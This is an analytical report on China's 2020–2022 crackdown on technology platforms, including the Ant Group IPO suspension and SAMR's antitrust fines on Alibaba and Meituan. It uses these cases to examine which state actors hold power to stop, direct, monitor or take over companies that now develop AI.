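# China's 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology platforms and what it shows about control of AI companies

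## The companies, the authorities and what control means

Between November 2020 and July 2022, the Chinese authorities stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined China's biggest online retailer a record sum, investigated China's main ride-hailing company and wrote new rules on competition and data. Journalists and scholars call this the tech crackdown. It targeted platform companies, whose online services connect many users, sellers or drivers. The pressure began to ease in the spring of 2022, and some of the same companies now develop advanced artificial intelligence.

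When the Chinese state overrules a technology company, the decision may come from Xi Jinping himself, the Communist Party's general secretary since 2012, or from an agency with its own mandate and rivals. If the company had very powerful AI, the same people might not make the decision, and the company might not still give way. The crackdown offers some evidence because several agencies moved against several companies within two years, so their actions can be compared.

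### The companies and the course of events

Alibaba, which Jack Ma co-founded, is China's largest e-commerce company. Its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment app Alipay and built a large lending business on top of it. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, and Didi dominates ride-hailing. The founder of a hedge fund set up DeepSeek as a small AI laboratory in Hangzhou in 2023, after the crackdown. It became famous in January 2025 with an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links DeepSeek's breakthrough with faster adoption of AI in China. Alibaba and Tencent also train large models, so all three count as frontier AI developers, which are companies that work on general-purpose models near the limit of current capability.

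Before 2020, regulators were lenient with the platforms. *Agility Over Stability* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2022) describes a swing from tolerance to aggressive enforcement within a few months, starting with Ant, which had to call off its listing 48 hours before trading. *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* (Lilian Zhang) puts the lost market value in the trillions of dollars. The fines were small by comparison. Fortune (2021) reported that Alibaba's came to 4% of its annual domestic sales, less than many had feared.

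| Date | Who acted in public | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Jack Ma | Criticises Chinese financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai |
| 3 November 2020 | Shanghai Stock Exchange | Suspends Ant's listing |
| November 2020 | Market regulator (SAMR) and other agencies | Summon 27 internet companies; SAMR drafts competition guidelines for platforms |
| December 2020 | SAMR | Opens an investigation of Alibaba |
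| 10 April 2021 | SAMR | Fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) |
| 2 July 2021 | Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Opens a review of Didi, two days after its New York listing |
| October 2021 | SAMR | Fines Meituan, a food-delivery platform |
| 16 March 2022 | Vice-Premier Liu He | Calls for market-friendly policies |
| 29 April 2022 | Politburo, with Xi in the chair | Promises support for the platform economy |
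| 21 July 2022 | CAC | Fines Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and two executives 1 million yuan each |
| December 2022 to July 2023 | Financial regulators | Let Ant's consumer finance arm raise 10.5 billion yuan, then close their investigations with fines of 7.12 billion yuan on Ant and 2.99 billion on Tencent |

The crackdown's end is harder to date than its beginning. Reuters' *TIMELINE-China takes steps to ease up on regulatory crackdown as economy slows* (2022) places the first conciliatory gestures in February 2022, yet the Didi fine came almost three months after the Politburo promised its support. Fortune (2023) treated the July 2023 fines on Ant and Tencent as the signal that the campaign was over. Ma had already given up control of Ant that January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

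### Who answers to whom

The Communist Party directs the government, which is why writers on China speak of a party-state. In 2022 the Party's Central Committee had 204 full members, its Politburo 25 and the Politburo Standing Committee seven. Ultimate power lay with those seven, according to *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) by USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. After Mao Zedong's death, Party leaders tried to prevent a return to one-man rule by making the general secretary seek consensus in the Standing Committee. USCC argues that Xi Jinping has reversed this by raising his own authority and moving decisions from government ministries to Party bodies.

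The general secretary looks weaker on paper. *Mapping the power of the Party Centre* (Li, 2021) examines the Party's 2020 rules for the Central Committee's work and finds that they give the general secretary no veto or casting vote on national policy. But only the general secretary can call meetings of the Politburo and its Standing Committee and set their agendas, so one who expects to lose an argument can put off the meeting. Most of this dates back to the Party charter of 1982, but the rules also include a formal power to direct the Party's coordinating commissions, which had not appeared in published rules before. CCP Watch, a site that follows Party documents, dates the rules' release to 13 October 2020, three weeks before Ant's listing collapsed. The timing doesn't prove a connection to Ant, but the rules describe the office as it stood when the crackdown began.

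Such rules may not constrain anyone much. USCC says leaders apply them when it suits them, and gives the example of Jiang Zemin, who was 71 when he imposed a retirement age of 70 on the leadership in 1997. This removed a rival, but Jiang stayed on. Xi's own position looks strong. In *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, Wu (2026) reports that Xi's purge of two top generals had left the Party's military commission with only one member besides Xi. Since Xi can remove colleagues on that scale, he has little need of a casting vote. Wu also reports that observers widely expect him to get a fourth five-year term in 2027.

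Party commissions coordinate policy across the ministries. Hope, Johnson and colleagues list ten such bodies in *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations*, five of them headed by Xi in mid-2025. The Party has never published a list, so they took theirs from an online encyclopedia. Their list omits the National Security Commission, which Xi also chairs and which assesses threats and coordinates security policy. The commissions have no legal means of enforcement, so they depend on ministries and regulators to issue rules and penalties.

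Most of those ministries and regulators are under the State Council, China's cabinet. A minister cannot give orders to another minister or to a provincial Party secretary, who holds the same rank. Disputes therefore go up the hierarchy until a central leader settles them. Specialists call this system "fragmented authoritarianism", in which the top leaders decide and each ministry or province then interprets the decision in its own way.

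The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, oversees financial stability. One separate regulator covers banking and insurance, and another covers the securities markets. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is in charge of online content and data security, is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security.

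More authorities are involved in AI. Sheehan's 2026 guide, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of binding AI rules and the NDRC as the coordinator of policy across ministries. The industry ministry provides technical support and works on applications, the science ministry advises the leadership on where the technology is heading, and the Ministry of State Security helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. Nearly all Chinese AI regulation comes from bodies at this level. The bodies above them provide direction and approval and, in Sheehan's account, usually stay out of the detail.

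### The reorganisation of 2018

SAMR, the PBOC and the CAC entered the crackdown with powers they had held for less than three years. Those powers came from the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies*, published in March 2018.

Until then, three bodies had enforced competition law. The NDRC took price cases, the Ministry of Commerce reviewed mergers, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce pursued companies that abused a dominant position. The plan moved all three roles to the new SAMR. It also made SAMR responsible for food safety, product quality and company registration, so competition was only one of its many duties.

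In finance, the plan merged the banking and insurance regulators and moved the drafting of important laws and basic prudential rules for both industries to the PBOC. Prudential rules limit the risks a lender may run, for example by setting how much capital it must hold. The stated reasons for the changes were unclear duties, overlaps and gaps in supervision. Securities regulation stayed with a separate agency, so the officials who approved share sales and those who oversaw lending still worked under different chiefs.

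The plan turned a Party "leading group" on the internet, a looser kind of committee, into the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The commission's office, the CAC, also took over a national network security centre from the industry ministry, which gave it a technical body of its own.

The general intention was public by then, because earlier that month, two and a half years before Ma's speech, the State Council (2018) had published a Party decision calling for stronger anti-monopoly functions and better protection against systemic financial risk. Whether the new structure caused the later enforcement or only made it easier is still disputed.

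### Four powers of control

A state's "control" of a company can mean at least four different powers, and a controller may have some of them without the others. At a restaurant, for example, a health inspector can stop the business by closing the kitchen. The owner can direct it by deciding that it will serve fish. A bookkeeper with access to the till and the invoices can see what it is doing. A bank can take over the premises and the ovens if the owner fails to repay a loan. But the inspector has no say in the menu, and the bank may never have known what went on in the kitchen.

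In much of the timeline above, the authorities stopped companies from doing something or fined them for things they had already done, but they also gave directions. Regulators told Alipay to split off its loan business and hand customer data to a new credit-scoring venture with state shareholders, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Hong Kong Free Press. If the report is right, that order would have directed the company's actions and also given the state access to the data and part-ownership of the venture.

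Of the authorities' powers, the ability to see what companies are doing is the easiest to overrate. Angela Zhang argues that China's top leaders are chronically short of information because regulators who know that growth is the priority have little reason to report trouble. Leaders in that position may learn of a problem too late, even though they can stop almost anything. This shortage of information could matter more with AI. The authorities can halt a share sale by instructing a stock exchange, but they need engineers and access to find out what a company is training on its own computers.

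### Three candidates

Three different parties might hold these powers. The first is the top leader, Xi, with everyone else carrying out his decisions. The second is the set of Party and state commissions, ministries and regulators, which have their own staff, legal mandates and quarrels. The third is the companies themselves. They know their technology better than any official does, and Zhang describes them as skilled at lobbying the leadership and playing regulators off against one another. That skill partly explains why regulation was lenient before 2020.

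These answers can be combined. In Zhang's account, top leaders are generalists who delegate most decisions to specialised regulators, and the regulators watch for signals from above. AI policy has worked in a similar way. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, Xi instructed in 2025 that AI development should make full use of a "new national system", a phrase for coordinated effort under Party direction, and the industry ministry then worked out how to do it. The phrase doesn't specify which companies to fund or restrain, so whoever decides that also has some power, even if Xi can overrule the decision.

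Different candidates may also hold different powers. Xi could hold the power to stop a company while a regulator has the best information about it and its founder continues to direct the daily work.

### Why attribution is hard

The Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* calls Chinese politics a "black box". Leaders deliberate in secret, and an agency then announces the decision in its own name. SAMR announced the Alibaba fine, and the CAC announced the Didi fine. Each notice would have looked the same whether the agency had acted alone, sought approval from above, or obeyed an order from Xi.

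Even appointments can go unannounced. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* reported that Cai Qi had replaced Xi as chair of the commission above the CAC and would still answer to him. Xinhua, the state news agency, had covered an earlier cybersecurity meeting where Cai was the most senior official present, but had not mentioned a change of leadership. The government also never announced the NDRC's role as coordinator of AI policy. Sheehan pieced it together and warns that parts of the guide are informed speculation.

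Journalists fill the gaps with anonymous sources, who can be well placed and still mislead. On 9 June 2022 Reuters reported, citing two such sources, that the government had tentatively approved a revival of Ant's share sale. That same month, according to Hong Kong Free Press, the authorities played down reports that they had even begun to discuss it. The problem gets worse when others repeat a claim without its sourcing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states as fact that Xi personally intervened to block Ant's listing, a claim the press first attributed to unnamed officials.

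Official texts are not much more reliable as a guide. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed new regulations for the Party's commissions, and Xinhua's official report, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), referred to strengthening centralised and unified leadership. Hope and colleagues showed that the text can be read in two opposite ways. Its warning against overstepping boundaries could be Xi's instruction to the commissions or a rebuke to Xi. The report left out the usual phrases that honour Xi as the Party's core, but so had two of 28 earlier reports, both on dull subjects. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, doubted that anyone was restraining Xi and thought the regulations were more likely a way to get his decisions carried out. Xi's standing in late 2026 favours Bishop's reading.

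Some kinds of evidence are more reliable than others. A signed penalty decision shows which agency acted and on what legal ground, though not who asked for it. Companies listed abroad must disclose the orders they receive to investors. Conflict between agencies is perhaps the most informative evidence. When one regulator clears a deal and others halt it days later, the reversal suggests that someone above the first regulator made the decision.

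## How the Ant Group share sale was stopped

According to the South China Morning Post, Ant's executives had obtained approval for their prospectus at the highest regulatory levels only weeks before the share sale collapsed. Ant planned to sell about 3.3 billion shares, half in Shanghai and half in Hong Kong, with trading in both cities due to begin on 5 November 2020. Estimates of the proceeds run from $34 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on whether they include the extra shares Ant could sell if demand was strong. Reuters put the figure at $37 billion. The only publicly known formal decision to stop the sale came from a stock exchange.

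### A lender that lent little of its own money

Ant Group's chairman, Eric Jing, told investors in the prospectus published in Hong Kong on 27 October 2020 that Ant was a technology company and not a financial institution. By then credit was Ant's largest source of revenue, and its share of the total had grown from 25% in 2017 to 39% in the first half of 2020.

Alipay users could borrow through Huabei, a virtual credit card, or Jiebei, a short-term consumer loan. Ant found the borrowers and supplied the software that assessed them, while about 100 partner banks provided most of the money. The banks paid Ant a fee linked to the amount of credit outstanding.

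The credit that Ant arranged in this way rose from 647 billion yuan at the end of 2017 to 2,154 billion yuan (about $320 billion) in June 2020. About 98% of the June 2020 total had been funded by other institutions or sold to investors as securities. Ant held only 36.2 billion yuan of loans on its own balance sheet. Its credit revenue in the first half of 2020 was 28.6 billion yuan, of which 1.4 billion was interest on its own lending and nearly all the rest was fees.

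Regulators worried about how this affected a lender's incentives. A company that funds 2% of a loan and earns a fee on the whole amount gains from lending more, even if some borrowers can't repay, because the banks bear most of the loss. Ant answered that the banks made their own decisions on each loan and that its data helped them reach people the banks had long ignored. Both points can be true, but a bank that relies on Ant to find and assess its customers isn't a very independent check on Ant.

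Supervision was weak as well. *China Fintech* (2020), by attorneys at the law firm Akin Gump, explains that online micro-lenders answered to local financial offices, not the national banking regulators. Ant ran its small-loan business through two companies registered in Chongqing. The local offices had many other duties and, in the attorneys' view, were poorly equipped to oversee lenders that had become important to the whole financial system.

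The national regulators had been trying to close this gap for some time. About five years earlier, the PBOC had tried to regulate Ant's payment and wealth-management businesses. Ma bypassed the PBOC and went to the central government, and the PBOC dropped the plan, according to *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020), a Reuters investigation based on anonymous interviews with officials, executives and investors. Ant denied that Ma had bypassed the regulators.

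Regulators acted again in 2020, well before Ma's speech. Dawn's *China issues rules for online bank lending* (2020) reported that the banking and insurance regulator proposed limits on banks' online consumer loans in May. In July the PBOC asked the competition authority to investigate Alipay and its rival, Tencent's payment service, according to The Edge Singapore. On 11 September the State Council and the PBOC issued rules for financial holding companies, which are groups that own several kinds of financial business. These groups would need a PBOC licence and have to meet capital requirements. Ant disclosed the rules in its prospectus and planned to comply by placing its licensed financial businesses under a single subsidiary, which would have kept the rest of the group outside the new rules.

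### From the speech to the suspension

Ma spoke at the Bund Summit in Shanghai on Saturday 24 October, the day after Ant had set its share price. Interconnected's *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit Speech* gives a full translation. Ma compared the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, to a club for the elderly. He argued that they treated the illnesses of old, complicated financial systems, whereas China's problem was that it barely had a financial system. He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral, and wanted them to lend based on data about the borrower. He also said regulators were trying to manage an airport with the methods of a railway station.

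Ma also quoted Xi twice, each time to support his own argument. A senior regulatory source told Zhai and colleagues that Ma believed he could attack the financial establishment and still keep the central leadership's support, and the quotations fit that account. People close to Ma knew the tone of the speech in advance and suggested that he soften it because senior regulators would be in the audience, but he refused.

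The public reaction to the speech was favourable at first. On 26 October, *Social Media Applauds Jack Ma's Detailed Critique of China's Financial Sector* (Mowbray, 2020) described a popular hashtag that praised Ma for daring to speak. Xi may have been told something different. According to Zhai and colleagues, the State Council's general office sent senior leaders, including Xi, a report on public sentiment about the speech, and some of the reports in circulation described that sentiment as negative. Financial regulators, some of them furious with Ma, were also compiling reports, including one on how Huabei encouraged poor and young people to take on debt. The negative reports weren't necessarily false, since Global Voices documented that online opinion did turn against Ma in November, but Xi was getting some of his information from the officials whom Ma had just insulted.

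Top leaders then asked for a thorough investigation of Ant's business, three of the sources told Reuters. Two said the regulators moved fast after receiving written instructions from officials including Liu He, the vice-premier who advised Xi on the economy.

On Monday 2 November the banking and insurance regulator and the PBOC published draft rules for online micro-lending and invited comments. Zhai and colleagues report that officials had rushed the draft out. China Daily's *Ant Group's IPO suspended* reported that those two agencies, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration summoned Ma, Jing and Simon Hu, Ant's chief executive, the same day. Such a "regulatory interview" is a warning and carries no penalty of its own. Fortune (2020) reported that Ant would face the same restrictions on capital and borrowing as banks.

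That night Xinhua published an article whose headline warned against talking casually. Its illustration showed a horse (*ma*) and clouds (*yun*), and the two Chinese words make up Ma's Chinese name. Many readers took it as a message to Ma, though Xinhua never confirmed this.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on Tuesday evening. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) relied on Article 26 of the trial rules for registering share sales on the exchange's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, and on Article 60 of the exchange's own rules for reviewing listings. The exchange reasoned that, because of the previous day's interview and a change in the regulatory environment that Ant had reported, Ant might no longer meet the listing conditions or disclosure requirements.

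The regulators held the interview and published the draft on Monday, and on Tuesday the exchange cited the interview and the changed regulatory environment as reasons to stop the sale. The exchange's rules allowed this, and investors need to know about a large change in the rules for a company's main business. But the legal ground can't explain the decision, because the state had created that ground itself a day earlier.

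*Ant Group's IPO in Shanghai and Hong Kong halted* (Yang, 2020) reports that Ant also suspended its Hong Kong listing, less than an hour after the announcement in Shanghai. Under the prospectus, neither offering depended on the other, so Ant could in principle have tried to go ahead in Hong Kong. But all its main regulators were against it, so the company didn't wait for a second order.

On Wednesday the securities regulator backed the exchange, calling its decision responsible and saying it had spared investors a hasty listing (Shi, 2020, *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse*). On Thursday, when trading should have begun, Ant and its underwriters halted the Shanghai offering and arranged refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes the halt as a decision by the company and its underwriters, which the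 exchange respected. So the regulators gave a warning, the exchange suspended the listing, and the company withdrew the offer. The exchange's two notices do not mention Xi or Liu He.

### What the draft rules would have cost Ant

Under the draft's best-known provision, an online lender would have to fund at least 30% of each loan it made jointly with a bank, Jiang (2020) reported in *Online small lending to face scrutiny*. No one could borrow more than 300,000 yuan, or more than a third of their average annual income over the previous three years. Akin Gump adds that lenders would need permission to lend outside their home province and that some would need registered capital of at least 5 billion yuan.

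A second provision, Article 12, limited how much the lenders themselves could borrow. For each yuan of its net assets, a lender could raise at most one yuan from sources such as bank loans and four yuan by issuing bonds or securities backed by its loans (China Justice Observer, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business*, 2020). One yuan of capital could therefore support at most six yuan of lending.

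Suppose that an online lender and its partner banks together lend 100 billion yuan, that they share losses in proportion to their funding, and that borrowers never repay 3% of the money:

| | Lender funds 2% | Lender funds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's share of the loans | 2 billion yuan | 30 billion yuan |
| Banks' share of the loans | 98 billion yuan | 70 billion yuan |
| Least capital the lender needs under both caps | 0.33 billion yuan | 5 billion yuan |
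| Lender's share of the loss | 0.06 billion yuan | 0.9 billion yuan |

The lender needs fifteen times as much capital for the same portfolio and bears fifteen times as much of any losses. If its fees stay the same, its return on capital falls steeply. It also has a much stronger reason to turn away borrowers who are unlikely to repay, which is what the regulators wanted.

By the same arithmetic, Ant would have needed at most about 108 billion yuan of capital, roughly half of the whole group's equity in June 2020. This assumes that all 2,154 billion yuan were joint loans, which would have made Ant's 30% share about 646 billion. The real figure would have been lower because the rule didn't cover loans that Ant referred to a bank and the bank funded entirely. Akin Gump's attorneys expected lenders to move towards such referrals.

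Ant could probably have survived the new rules, especially with the money from the share sale, but its valuation was more at risk. The offer price valued the company at HK$2.43 trillion (about $313 billion), which is easier to justify for a technology company that collects fees than for a lender that has to hold capital like a bank. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant’s IPO* argued that the price would have slumped once investors understood the rules. The securities regulator therefore had some basis for saying it was protecting investors, even if there were other reasons for stopping the sale.

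Regulators also kept the 30% rule after the share sale was stopped. The draft was not finalized, but in February 2021 the banking and insurance regulator put the requirement in an order to banks, translated by DigiChina as *Notice Concerning Further Standardizing Commercial Banks’ Internet Lending Operations* (2021). From January 2022, a bank's partner had to fund at least 30% of each joint online loan. The order also limited a bank's joint lending with any single partner to 25% of the bank's core capital. If the draft had been only a pretext for punishing Ma, the regulators would have had little reason to impose its main requirement on every bank in the country three months later.

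### Two accounts in the Wall Street Journal

On 12 November 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale. Reuters said the next day that the report cited Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter. By this account, Xi ordered regulators to investigate Ant and in effect to shut down the listing.

*Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun*, Na's Korean summary of the Journal's report, says that Xi was enraged after reading the speech. According to the same summary, the Journal said it was unclear whether Xi or another official had first proposed the halt. People who cite the report as proof of one-man rule tend to leave this out. A leader can be said to have "personally decided" to stop a share sale even if he only approved a regulator's proposal. In that case, the regulator chose the target and the timing and put the case to the leader.

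The report by Zhai and colleagues, published a week before the Journal's, is compatible with either version. Their sources said that angry regulators sent reports upwards, leaders then asked for an investigation, and instructions came back down through Liu He. The same regulators had wanted to restrain Ant for years. If that is right, Xi's decision mattered a great deal, but lower-ranking officials had prepared it.

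Kim's *Delay of China's Ant Group IPO* says the Journal's second account, published on 16 February 2021, cited Chinese officials and experts. It described an official inquiry before the planned listing, which found that Ant's investors included people with ties to Xi's political rivals. Among them were Jiang Zhicheng, a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin, and Li Botan, the son-in-law of Jia Qinglin, a former member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Jiang Zhicheng's private equity firm, Boyu Capital, held its stake through several layers of companies. Both men stood to make a great deal of money from the sale.

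Summaries of this second report disagree about Xi's motive. Kim presented the halt as a way to hold back potential rivals. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Journal described Xi as unconcerned about gains for former leaders' heirs but worried that the listing would widen the gap between rich and poor. Euromoney found the story well sourced but thought it felt like spin. One banker told the magazine that financial officials wanted to present their work as consistent with Xi's political aims. An official who wants to impress Xi also has a reason to credit him with the decision, so the same doubt applies to the Journal's first report. It applies less strongly there because the Reuters interviews support much of that report.

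### Testing the motives against the timing

The insult in Ma's speech best explains the timing of the suspension. Ant had priced its shares the night before he spoke, and the exchange suspended the listing ten days after the speech. Half of the dozen people whom Zhai and colleagues interviewed called the speech the trigger for a major escalation. But anger at the speech can't explain the new rules, because officials had already drafted them. Two of the sources said that Ant and other leading companies knew details of the draft weeks before it was published. Ma spoke only nine days before publication, so the companies would have known before his speech. Lufax, another online lender, had told investors to expect a required share of 20% to 30%. Ant denied having known the details, and its executives didn't mention the possible change in their two main calls with global investors.

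Financial risk, by contrast, explains the content of the rules, the regulators' moves in May, July and September, and the survival of the 30% requirement. It doesn't explain why anyone would let a company price its shares and take investors' orders before stopping the sale. Zhai and colleagues partly explain this by saying that the filings Ant published from late August surprised regulators with the scale and risk of its lending. But that still left about two months to act, and the listing review continued throughout.

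The agencies probably wanted different things. The securities regulator oversaw share sales and had a prized listing for a Chinese market, while the PBOC worried about the loans. Eswar Prasad, a Cornell economist quoted by Na, said Ant had become so influential that no single agency could rein it in. If he is right, the PBOC already had a case for stopping the listing but lacked the political backing to override the other officials who had approved it, and Ma's speech led to that backing.

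The theory about rival families fits the timing least well. An inquiry that reported in the last days of October could explain the late decision, but the summaries give no date for its findings. Boyu Capital's interest wasn't much of a secret either, since according to Euromoney it had played a key role in Ant's private fundraising in 2018. Stopping the listing delayed the families' profits but didn't take away their shares. It also hurt state investors, because China's pension fund and sovereign wealth fund held stakes. The ownership inquiry may have added to Xi's distrust of Ant, but there is little evidence that it was the deciding factor.

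Ant's case fits the swing from leniency to sudden intervention that Zhang describes, but the speech seems to have changed the order of events and the severity of Ant's treatment more than the direction of policy. Without the speech, Ant would most likely have listed on 5 November and faced much the same lending rules afterwards, with a falling share price and several million angry shareholders.

### Restructuring, retreat and the fine

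In September 2020 Ant had expected to put one subsidiary under the holding-company rules. According to Kim, the authorities demanded after the suspension that Ant itself become a financial holding company, and by February 2021 they had approved its plan to restructure on that basis. Supervision would then cover the whole group, not only the parts that already had financial licences.

Ant moved its consumer lending into a new licensed company, Chongqing Ant Consumer Finance, founded in June 2021. Ant owns only half of that company, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps Into Bond Market With 275 Million Debut Issue* (2025). The same restructuring included the state-backed credit-scoring venture and the instruction to separate the loan business from Alipay. The lending continued, and in August 2025 the new company was raising 2 billion yuan in its first bond issue, with the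 highest domestic credit rating.

Ma controlled Ant through a small company called Hangzhou Yunbo, without owning most of Ant himself. Yunbo managed two partnerships that together held 50.52% of Ant's shares in 2020. Ma owned 34% of Yunbo, and an agreement with its three other owners, all Ant executives or colleagues, gave him the final say there and so control of both partnerships' votes. Their combined holding was 53.46%, according to a filing published in 2023 by HKEX, the operator of the Hong Kong exchange.

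This structure let Ma give up control in January 2023 through a change in the voting arrangements alone, without selling shares or the state confiscating any. It isn't public whether a regulator told him to do it. But Ant had needed official approval for almost every important step for the previous two years, so even a voluntary offer would have been made under pressure.

A fine of 7.12 billion yuan closed the investigation in July 2023. It equalled about a third of Ant's profit in the first half of 2020. The lost listing, the extra capital and the change of control cost Ant and its founder far more than the fine did.

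Ma largely disappeared from public view after the speech. In December 2024, when he no longer controlled Ant, he spoke at its 20th anniversary. It was his first address to the company since it withdrew the share sale, according to Zhou in *Jack Ma makes rare speech at Ant Group’s 20th anniversary*. He talked about artificial intelligence and expressed confidence in Ant's next 20 years.

### The powers in the Ant case

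The authorities had overwhelming power to stop Ant. Ten days after the speech, a single exchange notice ended the largest share sale ever attempted. It helped the authorities that a listing needs official permission until trading starts. Ant had no court to turn to in the two days that remained, and its influence with senior officials, which had protected it against the PBOC five years earlier, no longer worked.

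Directing the company took much longer than stopping the share sale. During more than two years of restructuring, regulators had to negotiate plans, issue licences and decide which businesses could stay together. They set the structure and the capital, while Ant's managers continued to run the products. The state gained a share in parts of the business through the credit-scoring venture, but it didn't take over Ant or seize its assets when Ma lost control.

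The authorities' greatest weakness was in monitoring Ant's business. Ant had arranged more than 2 trillion yuan of credit through about 100 banks, all under national supervision, yet the size and risks of the business surprised regulators in 2020. They learned the details from filings that Ant had to publish to sell shares.

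## How the market regulator penalised Alibaba

SAMR, the market regulator, opened its case against Alibaba on 24 December 2020, exactly two months after Ma's speech. The law firm Slaughter and May describes a high-profile dawn raid on the company that day. On 10 April 2021, SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan. Xie's *A First Look at the RMB 18.2 Billion Anti-Monopoly Penalty Decision* gives the previous record in a Chinese competition case as 6.088 billion yuan.

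The Shanghai exchange had stopped Ant's listing with a brief notice, but SAMR explained its penalty against Alibaba at length. The BRICS Competition Law and Policy Centre's *Решение Главного государственного управления КНР по регулированию рынков об административном наказании* (2021), a Russian translation of the decision, is 17 pages long.

### Choose one of two

The case concerned a practice known in China as "choose one of two". SAMR found that from 2015 Alibaba pressed merchants on its shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, to stay off rival sites. Alibaba sorted merchants into seven tiers and concentrated on the top three, whose brands attract the most shoppers. Some of these merchants signed agreements not to open shops elsewhere or join rivals' sales events. More often, Alibaba's staff made the demand orally while negotiating a contract or a promotion. Around the big shopping festivals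 of 18 June and 11 November, they also sent merchants screenshots of rivals' promotion pages as a hint.

Alibaba used software to check whether merchants were obeying. It could remove those who weren't from the festival pages or put them on a "grey list", which barred them from major promotions until Alibaba verified that they had complied. Its harsher punishments were lowering merchants in search results and revoking their key-merchant status. Most merchants on the grey list complied.

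SAMR's evidence included meeting minutes, emails and chats from DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging app. Investigators also interviewed merchants and competitors. Once the regulator decided to investigate, it could learn a great deal about what Alibaba had done, but by then the practice was more than five years old.

Alibaba argued that merchants had signed voluntarily and received extra promotion in return, and that it needed exclusivity to protect its investment in them. SAMR replied that merchants generally preferred to sell on several sites and that some had received nothing for obeying. It added that Alibaba's spending on promotions benefited the whole platform and wasn't tied to any one merchant, so Alibaba could recover the money in other ways.

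The law bans this kind of exclusivity only for companies with a dominant position, so SAMR also had to define the market and measure Alibaba's share. Alibaba wanted to count only sites where businesses sell to consumers. SAMR also included sites where individuals sell, because platforms provide much the same service to both kinds of seller. Under that definition, Alibaba earned 71.17% of the ten largest platforms' service revenue in 2019 and handled 61.83% of the value of all goods sold online in China.

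Pekingnology's newsletter *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, which translates much of the decision into English, points out that these shares had fallen from 86.07% and 76.21% in 2015. The decline gives some support to Alibaba's argument that new competitors kept arriving, but the market was still very concentrated. SAMR measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index was 5,350 in 2019, and Alibaba's share alone accounts for about 5,065 of that (71.17 squared).

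### From 1% to 10%

Article 47 of the Anti-Monopoly Law sets the fine for abuse of dominance at 1% to 10% of the company's sales in the previous year. Article 49 tells the regulator to consider the nature, extent and duration of the violation. SAMR took Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, 455.712 billion yuan, and chose 4%:

455.712 billion × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan

SAMR said it had considered Alibaba's thorough self-examination and its steps to end the practice, as well as the factors in Article 49. It didn't show how these led to 4% rather than 3% or 6%.

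"Previous year" in practice meant the year before the investigation began. The annual report of SAMR's National Anti-Monopoly Bureau, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, shows the same method in several other cases. If SAMR had opened the Alibaba case eight days later, on 1 January 2021, it would presumably have used 2020 sales.

SAMR next penalised Meituan, the food-delivery platform, after finding that it had charged restaurants different commission rates and delayed their appearance on the app to push them into exclusive contracts. Meituan also had to return the deposits it had collected under those contracts.

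| | Alibaba | Meituan |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 24 December 2020 | April 2021 |
| Decision | 10 April 2021 | 8 October 2021 |
| Start of the abuse | 2015 | 2018 |
| Sales in China used | 455.7 billion yuan (2019) | about 114.7 billion yuan (2020) |
| Lowest possible fine (1%) | 4.56 billion yuan | 1.15 billion yuan |
| Highest possible fine (10%) | 45.57 billion yuan | 11.47 billion yuan |
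| Rate chosen | 4% | 3% |
| Fine | 18.228 billion yuan | 3.442 billion yuan |
| Deposits to return | None | 1.289 billion yuan |

Alibaba may have been fined at a higher rate than Meituan because its abuse lasted longer. But one percent of Alibaba's sales was more than Meituan's entire fine, so even a small adjustment to the rate, at the regulator's discretion, involved a great deal of money.

Neither Alibaba's nor Meituan's fine was unusual as a percentage of sales. Chinese authorities decided eleven abuse-of-dominance cases in 2021, with fines ranging from 1% to 6% of sales. The highest rate applied to a local water company in Yunnan, which paid 2.5 million yuan. In five cases the authorities also confiscated illegal gains, but not from Alibaba or Meituan. The two platforms still paid about 99% of the money collected in these cases because their sales were so large.

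### Sixteen points of guidance

The decision's binding orders required Alibaba only to stop restricting merchants, report on its progress within 15 days and pay a fine. SAMR attached an administrative guidance letter with 16 points, which covered much more of the business. According to Slaughter and May, it was the first time SAMR had published such a letter alongside a fine.

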